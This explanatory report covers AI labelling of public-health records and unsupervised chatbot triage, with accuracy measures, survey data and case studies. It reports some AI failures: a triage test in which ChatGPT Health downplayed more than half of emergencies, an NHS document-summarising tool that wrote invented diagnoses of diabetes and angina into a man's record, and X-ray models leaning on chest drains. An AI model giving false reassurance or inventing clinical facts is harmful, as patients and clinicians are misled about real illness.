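# Automated Labelling of Public-Health Data and AI Diagnosis Without Clinical Oversight

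## What the tools do and who checks them

Automated labelling of public-health data means using software to attach diagnoses or other categories to health records without a person reading each one. AI diagnosis without clinical oversight means software tells a patient what may be wrong, or how soon to seek care, and no qualified clinician reviews the answer before the patient acts on it. Both practices are older than large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language), but these models have made both far cheaper.

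The two practices are connected because the tools that advise patients are trained and tested on labelled records, so an error in the records can later lead to bad advice. Two kinds of harm matter most here. False reassurance means telling a person who needs care that it is unnecessary or can wait, or letting them conclude this. Dismissal of reported symptoms means giving a patient's own account less weight than its clinical content warrants. The usual safeguard against both is clinical oversight, in which a qualified clinician reviews the output and can change it. Tools differ greatly in how much oversight they get.

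### Four kinds of system

An automated labeller sorts records. The simplest kind is a keyword rule, such as one that tags every emergency department note containing "wheeze" as a breathing problem. Such a rule also tags notes containing "no wheeze", which is one reason health agencies have turned to language models. In *Large Language Models at Population Scale*, Tang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 192 papers on public-health uses of these models. Turning messy text into structured labels was the main role in 37 of the 53 papers on disease surveillance. McMurry and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 pick out symptoms from emergency notes at several hospitals. In countries with weak civil registration, other groups assign causes of death from verbal autopsies, which are interviews with relatives about how a person died. The labels usually go to analysts or other software, and the patient never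 sees them.

An image reader looks for disease in a picture. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed onto the market in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in a year. No specialist has to read the photograph first. Many image readers for mammograms and chest X-rays instead mark suspicious areas for a radiologist, who makes the diagnosis.

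A triage tool determines how soon a patient needs care and where. England's NHS 111 online takes a person through set questions and ends with an instruction, such as to call an ambulance, see a GP or manage at home. The same answers always lead to the same instruction.

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no fixed list of questions or results. A person describes a symptom in their own words, and the reply may name a cause, suggest a level of urgency, ask a question, or do all three. This flexibility makes a chatbot useful when a complaint is unclear, but it also makes testing hard, because someone must first decide what level of urgency the reply implies.

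### One complaint, from message to statistic

Suppose a 34-year-old man with asthma tells a chatbot that his inhaler has stopped helping and that he gets breathless on the stairs. The chatbot replies with a likely cause and some advice, and no clinician sees the exchange. If he decides what to do next from that advice alone, this is autonomous use, in which software output determines a patient's next step without clinician review. Physicians may well have helped develop the model. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' outputs over 600,000 times. But they were judging samples during development, and none of them reviews this man's exchange.

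He is still uneasy and tries an online triage service, where software sets the urgency of his case from his answers. He may get a call back from a nurse or no call at all, depending on the service and the result.

He goes to hospital, where a nurse and then a doctor examine him. This is the only point on the route where a clinician certainly looks at the patient, though software may still be involved. An image reader may move his chest X-ray up or down the radiologist's queue, and an AI scribe may listen to the consultation and draft the note. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a family doctor in rural Montana whose scribe drafts her visit notes and cuts the time she spends on data entry, medical coding and billing. A doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it, but on a busy night may sign without reading closely. If the draft omits that the patient's inhaler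 failed, the record will lack the detail that made his case urgent.

Overnight, a copy of the note goes to the health department. A labeller tags it "asthma" and adds one to the week's count of asthma attendances. Nobody who treated the man sees the tag. An epidemiologist watches the count for a jump and may check the tags against a sample of notes.

If the chatbot had persuaded him to wait until morning, there would have been no note to tag, and his case would not have been counted. Surveillance built on hospital records misses patients who stay at home on bad advice, however well the labeller works. Tang and colleagues contrast an error in clinical AI, which may affect a single patient, with an error in public-health AI, which can spread across a population. This contrast is fair for a hospital tool but fits a consumer chatbot poorly, because millions of people get answers from the same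 model, with the same blind spot.

### Measures of accuracy

A label is the category or diagnosis that a person or software attaches to a record, image or message. To judge whether a tool is wrong, a tester compares its output with a reference standard, which is the answer the tester treats as correct. This may be a laboratory result or the agreement of several doctors. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* announced a test of ChatGPT Health in which the reference standard was the urgency that three physicians settled on for each of 60 written cases, using the guidelines of 56 medical societies.

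The table below uses invented numbers. A thousand people describe symptoms to a tool, and 100 of them need emergency care by the reference standard.

| | Needs emergency care | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advises emergency care | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool advises something less urgent | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool clears, 810 of 900, or 90%. These two measures use the column totals as denominators, and the predictive values use the row totals. The positive predictive value is the share of the tool's alarms that are correct, 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of its all-clears that are correct, 810 of 830, or 97.6%.

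The 20 people in the lower left cell are cases of under-triage, meaning they received advice less urgent than the reference standard. The 90 in the upper right cell are cases of over-triage, meaning their advice was more urgent than the standard. On a scale with more than two levels, advice that is too low by any number of levels counts as under-triage, and advice that is too high counts as over-triage. It helps to check the denominator whenever a study reports a rate, because the same 20 missed emergencies are 20% of the emergencies and 2% of the users.

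Predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If the same tool is used on a thousand people of whom only 10 need emergency care, it catches 8, misses 2, and raises 99 false alarms among the other 990. The positive predictive value falls from 47% to about 7%, while the negative predictive value rises to 99.8%, even though the tool still misses one emergency in five. Advising all thousand people to stay at home would be right 99% of the time and catch no emergencies, so high overall accuracy or a high negative predictive value is weak evidence of safety when emergencies are rare.

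### How many people ask chatbots about health

The largest figures come from OpenAI, which reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million, did so in a given week. The same month, the company gave a figure of over 230 million a week for "health and wellness" questions, a wider category. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the 230 million in June, and five weeks later OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) raised it to more than 300 million. The increase of 70 million looks more like an occasional recount than sudden growth in July, because the figure had not changed for five months. The counts include people planning meals or comparing insurance, so they are an upper bound on the number who ask about symptoms.

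Independent researchers have asked people directly whether they use AI for health information, but each survey worded the question differently. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, reported that 25% of US adults had done so, based on a survey of more than 5,500 people in late 2025. The health-policy research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had done so in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* put the share at 34% in June, counting anyone who ever does so for at least one of eight reasons. The best evidence of growth comes from a question that KFF (2026) had asked before. In May, 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

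A narrower figure, the share of adults who use AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, is more useful for judging the risk of false reassurance. In KFF's March results, 16% of all adults had done this in the past year. Pew Research Center found 15% who use chatbots for that purpose. So roughly one American adult in six or seven uses a general chatbot for triage, whatever its maker built it for. In Britain, King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, a survey of 2,093 adults in March 2026, found that one in seven had turned to a chatbot instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service.

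Among Americans who used AI for physical health advice, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. But 14% of recent users told Raynes and Maese that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. The published projection from that answer, 14 million adults, is probably too high. West Health (2026), a partner in the survey, estimated that about 66 million adults in total use AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. A survey also cannot show how many of the skipped visits were needed, and some will have been for minor illnesses such as colds.

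### Why they ask

In KFF's March poll, the most common major reason for using AI was to get information quickly or immediately, cited by 65% of users. Being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was one for 18%. These access problems varied widely by age and income. The lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30 and 6% of those aged 50 and over, while cost was one for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000. Raynes and Maese also found a large income gap, with 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 turning to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. They also found that 21% of recent users had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past.

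British users pay nothing to see a GP, but waits can deter them as a fee would. IET's *One in seven turning to AI chatbots for health advice* reports that in the King's survey, 46% cited convenience, 39% were unsure whether their concern was serious enough for a GP, and 25% were waiting too long for NHS services. The 39% were in effect asking chatbots for triage.

There is less evidence on distance, and it comes from the developer. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from US "hospital deserts", places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. However, the state-by-state counts in the same document cover a whole sample month and add up to only about 555,000, so one of the two periods is presumably mislabelled. The company also found that seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8am to 5pm. This doesn't show that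 people used ChatGPT because clinics were closed, since 15 of the day's 24 hours fall outside that window.

### ChatGPT Health and the 40 million

About 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, but news reports have repeatedly described them as users of a product called ChatGPT Health. The figure cannot describe that product's users, because Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported it on 5 January, two days before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai wrote that about 40 million people were using "the tool" daily within weeks of its release, and Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) repeated the claim. Becker's Hospital Review's headline, *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, is wrong in a different way, because the count is worldwide.

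In its January design, the product was a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI opened it to a small group of early users, with a waiting list, and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI disclosed in July that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. On 23 July the company began offering a reworked version, named Health in ChatGPT, to logged-in US adults on its free and paid consumer plans. Users can now let the chatbot draw on their connected records in any conversation, which makes the product less separate from the chatbot than it was in January.

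Researchers reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies in a test, at a time when few people could use the product. The result may well hold for the ordinary chatbot, but that needs a separate test.

KFF noted in March that several other companies had launched dedicated health products to which users can upload their records. People still mostly use general tools. Among recent users in the survey by Raynes and Maese, 61% had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 55% had used AI built into web search, such as Google's summaries. People were also sharing their records before the dedicated products launched, and 41% of those who use AI for health told KFF that they had already given a chatbot personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

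At launch, OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and said it was meant to support clinicians' care, for example by helping people understand test results or prepare for an appointment. This wording matters legally because regulation depends largely on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients that its manufacturer declares. But the wording is in tension with OpenAI's own publicity, since a report it released the same week describes ChatGPT performing triage, and doing it well by the company's account. A San Francisco woman's mother, who was in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision, which the family put down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke, and the mother went to hospital.

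## Labelling public-health records by machine and checking the labels

The steps in labelling records by machine are much the same whether the software uses a list of keywords or a large language model. People define the categories and label a sample of records by hand. The agency then chooses a method, measures its errors on records not used to develop it, and decides which records still need a person.

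### Defining the categories and labelling a sample

A category needs a written definition before anyone can apply it consistently. For example, someone labelling restaurant reviews for "food poisoning" needs to know whether to include a reviewer who felt a bit off the next day. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, sorted messages to an online doctor service into four levels of urgency. They first labelled 50 messages separately and compared their answers, then refined their guideline over six rounds. Among other changes, they added a rule to judge urgency from the text alone and a flag for messages with too little information. Many of their disagreements were about whether a message called for a routine appointment or a prompt review by a clinician. Language models later performed worst on the prompt-review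 category.

At least two people should label some of the same records independently, because their agreement shows how clear the categories are. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Automated Multitier Tagging of Chinese Online Health Education Resources* (2025), a study at Shanghai's health promotion centre, reports a kappa of only 0.32 between two staff members who tagged the same 100 items. The centre's software reached 0.54 against human labels on 1,000 items, and the researchers concluded that it was more consistent than the staff. But the tasks differed. The two staff members had to choose from some 90,000 tags themselves, whereas the labels used to test the software came from keywords that staff wrote freely and experts converted into standard tags. Even so, when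 people agree this little, a tool's score against one person's labels is weak evidence that the tool is right.

The sample must also contain enough of the rare categories. A random sample of 300 records will include about six cases of a condition that affects 2% of people, which is too few to measure sensitivity. Researchers therefore often use keywords to find likely cases and add them to the sample, as Zhou and Li did. But the positive predictive value will then be higher in the sample than in ordinary records, where the condition is rarer. And if the sample includes only records that match the keywords, it will miss cases described in other words, so the test cannot show whether the labeller would detect them.

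### Choosing between rules, trained classifiers and prompted models

Keyword rules are cheap and fast, and anyone can see why a record received its label. They need labelled examples for testing but not for training. They work best on short, standardised text and fail on negation, misspelling and unanticipated wording.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns of words go with each label. It can run on an agency's own computers at low cost, and it usually gives a probability with each label, which helps identify doubtful records. Its main drawback is that people must first label hundreds or thousands of examples. If the definition changes, they may have to relabel many of them.

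A prompted language model receives the definition in ordinary language, sometimes with a few worked examples, and needs no further training. Staff can rewrite the definition in an afternoon, which is an advantage in an outbreak. However, small changes in the prompt can change the labels, each record costs more to process, and using a company's model may require sending patient data outside the agency.

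Sakai and Lam (2026), in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, reviewed 65 studies published up to September 2024. Researchers fine-tuned a model (continued its training on labelled examples) in 35 of the studies and relied on prompts in 17. Sakai and Lam concluded that large language models consistently beat older machine-learning methods. But they counted BERT and its relatives as large language models, and because these smaller models normally need labelled training examples, the conclusion does not support choosing prompting over fine-tuning.

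The choice of method depends mostly on the task. Tang and colleagues found that prompting usually suffices for extracting events from news and outbreak bulletins, while fine-tuning matters more for highly structured or sensitive work such as coding causes of death. *Improving Drug Identification in Overdose Death Surveillance using Large Language Models* (Funnell and colleagues, 2025) found that a trained classifier beat prompted models at identifying the drugs named in US death records. An agency can also combine methods. MedCoder, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to code death certificates, has a dictionary to handle spelling and synonyms, written rules to analyse the sequence of causes, and a machine-learning model that focuses on common causes of death.

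### The UK Health Security Agency evaluation

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) tested eleven open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such models, so the UK Health Security Agency could keep sensitive records on its own computers. The team built 16 tasks from 13 datasets, seven of which it had labelled itself. The texts included restaurant reviews, GP registration forms, news headlines and official guidance. They developed the prompts on a fifth of each dataset and tested them on the rest. In the main results, the models saw no worked examples.

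The team scored the models by F1, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity into one number that is high only when both are high. Its main measure, micro-F1, weights each label by how often it occurs. When each record gets exactly one label, micro-F1 equals the share of records the model labels correctly.

For gastrointestinal illness, the models read Yelp reviews and decided whether the writer might have fallen ill. Every review contained a word associated with such illness, so a keyword rule would have flagged them all. The eleven models scored between 82% and 94%. They scored much lower on contact classification, between 22% and 53%. For that task, they read 254 invented answers in the style of questionnaires from the 2022 mpox outbreak and sorted each contact by a protocol that experts had written for that outbreak. On a third task, extracting the drugs involved in side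 effects from long journal articles, no model scored above 36%.

A model can recognise a description of food poisoning from general knowledge, but it has to learn the mpox protocol from the prompt. *LLMs in Public Health*, a post Harris wrote in a personal capacity, reports that ten worked examples of the protocol helped greatly, raising the best score to nearly 80%. Some other low scores had little to do with understanding. One model scored 44% on news headlines largely because it could not format its answers as required.

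These results are a starting point from 2024. The team updated them in February 2025, but none of the models is recent now, and the team described the scores that models got without worked examples as a reasonable lower bound. Scores differed widely between tasks, so an agency can't assume that a model that does well on one kind of record will do well on another. Those differences are more likely to last than the scores themselves.

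Harris also describes a use that was close to deployment. England screens some new arrivals for tuberculosis. Each year, staff work through thousands of GP registration forms because existing software cannot match the place of birth to a country. The models identified the country correctly for 82% to 93% of 8,000 such entries. An error could mean that someone who should be screened never gets an invitation.

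### Death certificates, emergency departments and outbreak reports

Coding death certificates is the most established use. Doctors describe causes of death in their own words, and a statistics office converts these into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). According to HHS's *MedCoder*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI uses, the CDC system raised the share of deaths coded automatically from 70–75% to over 85%. *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US* (Anderson, 2023) gives the turnaround as under a day for automatically coded records and one to two weeks for those that need manual work. The 85% figure includes every record the software codes, whether or not the codes are correct. The entry describes the coding as accurate but gives no error rate.

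In *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) worked with Portugal's national health directorate on about 843,000 certificates. Their preferred model, a small version of Meta's LLaMA that they trained on the certificates, chose the same code as human coders for 80.6% of test records. A BERT classifier did just as well, at 80.8%.

But the average over certificates doesn't show how poorly the model did on rare causes. The data contained 3,644 codes, and a small number of them covered most deaths. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each code with equal weight, was only 20%. Accuracy also fell to 53% for people who died before the age of 25. One likely reason is that young people die more often from accidents and other external causes, which the model coded correctly 44% of the time. Coutinho and colleagues point out that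 the under-25s hardly affect the overall result, since there were fewer than 400 of them in the test set. But the model would be a poor source for anyone studying deaths among young people.

Other countries are testing similar methods. *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea* (Lee and Im, 2025) used 693,587 certificates to develop a classifier at the national statistics office. In Sierra Leone, where many people die outside health facilities, *Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and physicians used interviews with relatives to assign causes to 6,939 deaths. According to Wen and colleagues' *Correction* (2026), at least one model performed well for 21 of 30 causes, with scores from 0.78 to 0.99, but none did for the other nine. The best model may also differ from one cause to the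 next.

The usual aim of labelling emergency-department records is to detect outbreaks early. Nextgov/FCW's *The CDC placed early bets on AI* (2025) describes the CDC's National Syndromic Surveillance Program, which collects de-identified data from thousands of emergency departments, as one of the agency's longest-running programmes to adopt AI. Tang and colleagues cite work by Goncalves and others that used a language model to identify cases in health records and a statistical method to search for clusters of those cases in space and time. This combination detected local outbreaks earlier than case counts alone. Tang and colleagues also report that prompted models were better than keyword rules at turning the World Health Organization's outbreak bulletins into structured records.

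Most of this evidence comes from old records whose outcomes the researchers already knew. CDC lists 103 uses of AI as of the end of 2025, which suggests wide adoption but does not show how often the labels are wrong in routine use.

### An average score that hides missed emergencies

In Zhou and Li's study, the four levels were self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. They tested models on 300 messages and used macro-F1 as the main score. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, each with twelve worked examples in the prompt, scored almost the same, at 0.475 and 0.464. Someone choosing between them by that score might well pick Llama, because it can run on a hospital's own computers.

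Only 26 of the messages described emergencies. Haiku identified 17 of them, a sensitivity of 65%, and Llama identified 11, or 42%. This difference was not apparent in their average scores because Llama did better on self-care, and macro-F1 gives self-care and emergencies equal weight. GPT-4o-mini had a lower average than either, at 0.404, but identified 16 of the emergencies. It rated only one of the 63 messages that needed urgent or emergency attention as less than urgent, while Haiku and Llama each underrated eight in this way.

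These three models put every emergency they missed one level down, in the group for review within 24 to 48 hours. This is better than advising self-care, but far too slow for someone having a stroke.

With only 26 emergencies, the 95% confidence intervals for emergency sensitivity are wide, from 46% to 85% for Haiku and from 23% to 62% for Llama, so the study cannot establish which is safer. It does show why testers should report emergency sensitivity separately, along with the number of emergencies.

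The labels are another weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled all the messages first, and the two researchers then changed 38% of its labels in the test set. No clinician decided the final labels. The competing classifiers trained on 700 messages with Sonnet's uncorrected labels, which probably lowered their scores. The best of them scored 0.378, which is weak evidence of how well a classifier would do with good training labels.

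### Sending uncertain records to a person

A labeller can leave some records undecided. MedCoder rejects causes of death that are complex or often miscoded and leaves them to human coders. This works when staff already know which categories are hard to code correctly.

Another approach uses the model's uncertainty. Coutinho and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction to have their model return a set of possible codes for each certificate. They used a separate batch of labelled certificates to work out how large the sets must be to contain the correct code 90% of the time, their chosen target. Most certificates needed only one code. Those with several are obvious candidates for a human coder, who can start from a short list. But the 90% is an average over all certificates, so the sets may miss the correct code much more often in a difficult group such as the under-25s. It also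 depends on new certificates resembling the old ones.

Zhou and Li tried accepting a label whenever two models agreed and sending the other messages to a person. The person would have had to read 32% to 43% of messages, depending on the pair of models. When the models agreed, their label was right only 54% to 60% of the time. Agreement on self-care was fairly reliable, but agreement on prompt review was right only about one time in four. Two models can easily make the same mistake, especially when the category is vague.

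Any such rule leaves some records that no person reads. An agency should therefore have someone check a random sample of the software's high-confidence labels, since errors among them will otherwise never be found.

### Correcting a count for labelling errors

Suppose a health department runs a labeller over 100,000 patients' records to find a condition that 2% of the patients have. With a sensitivity of 90%, the labeller finds 1,800 of the 2,000 true cases. With a specificity of 97%, it also wrongly flags 2,940 of the other 98,000 records. Of the 4,740 records it flags, 38% are correct. Anyone who counts the flags will report a prevalence of 4.74%, more than twice the true figure.

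If the department knows the error rates, it can work backwards. Let *p* be the true prevalence and *a* the apparent rate, meaning the share of records that the labeller flags. The flagged records are the true cases it catches plus the other records it wrongly flags:

*a* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives:

*a* = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

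Solving for *p* gives the corrected prevalence:

*p* = (*a* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0174 / 0.87, which is exactly 2%.

The correction works only if the error rates from the test still hold for the records it is applied to. The table shows what happens when those rates have changed but the department still uses 90% and 97%. The true prevalence is 2% in every row.

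| Actual error rates | Share flagged | "Corrected" prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 97% | 4.74% | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity 70%, specificity 97% | 4.34% | 1.5% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | 6.70% | 4.3% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 2.78% | −0.3% |

The third row could be a second district where doctors write longer notes that mention more conditions they have ruled out. The department would conclude that the disease is twice as common there, when only the style of the notes differs. The last row could be the first district a year later, after an update improved the labeller. The disease would seem to have vanished, though the negative result at least makes it clear that something is wrong. Specificity matters so much because the condition is rare. A change of one percentage point adds or removes 980 false flags, about half the number of true cases.

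Error rates vary in practice. When Coutinho and colleagues tested their model on deaths from the last six months of 2021, which they had left out of training, its accuracy fell from 80.6% to 74.7% overall and from 78% to 70% for diseases of the circulatory system. *LAVA* (2025), a paper on using language models to assign causes of death, cites work on verbal autopsies in which Pramanik and colleagues model how a classifier's errors differ between countries.

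A department can fix this by labelling a fresh sample by hand in each place and period, but the sample has to be large. If the department checks 300 records without the condition and finds nine false flags, it estimates specificity at 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 94.4% to 98.4%. Across that interval, the corrected prevalence in the example ranges from zero to about 3.6%, even if the department knows the sensitivity exactly.

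### Harm to a statistic and harm to a patient

A corrected count can be accurate while thousands of individual labels are wrong. In the example, the formula recovers the 2% figure but cannot identify which 2,940 of the flagged records are mistakes. Errors can also cancel out. If a labeller misses 200 cases and wrongly flags 200 other people, the total is correct but 400 records are wrong. Such errors may be acceptable in a weekly surveillance report, where only the total matters, although a wrong total can still do harm, for example by hiding an outbreak. Once a label enters a patient's own record, each error matters to that patient, and correcting the total does not fix it.

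Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported for Fortune that a London man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his notes with him. They found a summary produced by Annie, an Anima Health AI tool that GP practices use to process incoming documents.

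The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary did not mention it. The summary described chest pain and breathlessness, probably due to angina from coronary artery disease. It also listed a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes from the previous year, and medicines with their doses. It gave the hospital's name and address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City. That looks like placeholder text, but nobody has publicly explained where it came from, and Anima did not answer Fortune's questions.

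The false entry is well documented, because Nolan saw the records and an NHS representative, Matthew Noble, acknowledged the mistake. The link between the entry and the screening letter is inferred, but the inference is strong because this entry had introduced diabetes into the patient's record.

Noble called the case a one-off human error. He said that staff must review every document before filing it, and that a staff member had noticed the mistakes in this one. That person was then distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. So this was not automation bias, in which a reviewer accepts a machine's output without enough checking. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when the software produces completely inaccurate summaries.

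The man suffered little more than an evening's worry, because he knew he was healthy and a nurse asked the right question. The same worker pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might never have noticed the error. The entry could have done more harm in an emergency, when a doctor who did not know him might have relied on its list of medicines or attributed new chest pain to his supposed angina.

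## Choosing the correct answer for training and testing

A diagnostic tool trained on wrongly labelled records tends to reproduce the mistakes. If the test answers contain the same mistakes, the test counts those errors as correct. The choice of reference standard therefore limits how good a tool can become and how much anyone can learn about its faults.

### Six possible reference standards

| Reference standard | Cost | Main bias | What it misses |
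|---|---|---|---|
| Text mined from doctors' reports | Very low per record | What doctors choose to write, and how | Findings the report leaves out |
| One doctor's reading | Moderate, or low if recorded during routine work | That doctor's habits | Whatever that doctor overlooks |
| A panel of doctors | High | Errors the doctors share | Disease that doesn't show in the material they see |
| A laboratory test | Varies by test | Doctors choose whom to test | Untested patients, and disease too early to detect |
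| The later outcome | Low if records exist, but slow | Access to treatment changes the outcome | Patients who move away or drop out |
| The patient's own report | Moderate, because few archives hold it | Wording of the questions, mood and expectations | Disease without symptoms |

The MURA dataset shows the weakness of relying on one reader. Radiologists at Stanford marked each X-ray study of an arm, hand or shoulder as normal or abnormal while writing their usual report. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, re-read 714 of the studies. The original label was "abnormal" for 92% of the studies in which he found a fracture, but for only 60% of those in which he found worn joints. The MURA paper did not define "abnormal", and some radiologists may have regarded worn joints as normal for the patient's age. Oakden-Rayner is also only one reader, so his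 disagreement with the labels does not prove who was right.

Having several doctors label each case reduces the effect of one doctor's mistakes, but they still need a rule for settling disagreements, whether about an X-ray or about how urgently a patient needs care. In *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation*, researchers in São Paulo compared software that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray with a radiologist's report, and found an average difference of 7.68 months. The software's average error was 4.38 months on an American test set that six radiologists had read. The software may work less well on Brazilian children, but the single radiologist's mistakes could also account for some of the apparent error.

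A later outcome often depends on who gets care, even if it looks more objective than an opinion. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* describes a model that predicts knee replacement. Black participants in one of its two source datasets were less likely than others to have knee surgery, so a model trained on surgery may partly learn who obtains an operation. Using healthcare costs to measure illness has the same flaw, because patients who receive less care have lower costs. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues on how using costs this way could disadvantage Black patients.

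### Labels mined from chest X-ray reports

Few research teams can pay radiologists to re-read 100,000 X-rays, but hospitals already hold a written report for each one. *ChestX-ray8* (2017) describes how researchers at the US National Institutes of Health used such reports to label X-rays in bulk. They chose eight keywords, such as "pneumonia" and "effusion" (fluid around the lung), and searched the hospital's archive for reports that contained them. Software then removed mentions where the radiologist had ruled out the finding or expressed uncertainty about it. Each X-ray received the remaining keywords as labels, or "Normal" if none remained. The team soon expanded the collection to 14 findings and 112,120 images, now known as ChestX-ray14.

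Both removal steps can go wrong. The software may miss a negation, as keyword rules often do, and a phrase such as "cannot exclude effusion" has no correct yes-or-no label. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists both as common errors of rule-based labellers and notes that ChestX-ray14 often reduces uncertain findings to yes or no. When the software drops an uncertain mention and finds no other keyword, it labels a doubtful X-ray as normal. A tool trained on many such labels can learn to give false reassurance.

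*CheXpert* (2019), a Stanford dataset of 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients, keeps "uncertain" as a third label. According to *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021), the CheXpert labeller searches the report's summary, called the Impression, for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It classes each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, then combines the mentions into one label for each finding.

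Developers must still decide how to handle "uncertain" labels when training a model. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes several options, including leaving out every record with an uncertain label, or training a model on the clear records and using it to predict labels for the rest. The CheXpert team found that different approaches suited different findings. Leaving out uncertain records means the tool never learns from the patients whose X-rays are hardest to read.

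### Findings the reports left out

Even software that read every report perfectly would miss findings that are on the image but not in the text. A radiologist may write only "no change compared to previous" about a patient with a long-standing condition, or omit a finding that doesn't matter to the doctor who ordered the X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner measured the combined effect by looking at 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label and accepting the label if the image could plausibly show the finding. The dataset's creators had reported that all their labels for an enlarged heart were correct when checked against reports, but he could accept only 70% on the images. For fluid around the lung, the figures were 93% and 74%. The comparison is imperfect, because the creators had checked their labeller on reports from a different collection and each of his percentages could be off by more than ten points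 with so few images. But almost every label that both had checked had a lower percentage on the images, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Only 14% of the "emphysema" labels were correct. Emphysema usually means a lung disease, but most of the X-rays with this label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The software had matched the word without distinguishing between its two meanings.

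### Detecting the drain instead of the collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In ChestX-ray14, about 80% of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. In many of them the lung no longer looks collapsed, presumably because the treatment has worked.

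A model trained on these labels can score well by detecting the chest drain. This is shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that goes along with the right answer in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested a reproduction of a well-known published model and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

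Patients without a drain most need the tool, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Bad labels may explain some of the gap, because Oakden-Rayner accepted only 60% of the "pneumothorax" labels on X-rays without drains. Either way, the overall figure is a poor guide to how the tool would perform on untreated patients.

The shortcut persists in newer models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites work by Sourget and colleagues in which six models trained on images paired with text all did better on X-rays with drains. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. This is a single case, and such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but this one at least gave a reader reason to reject the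 answer.

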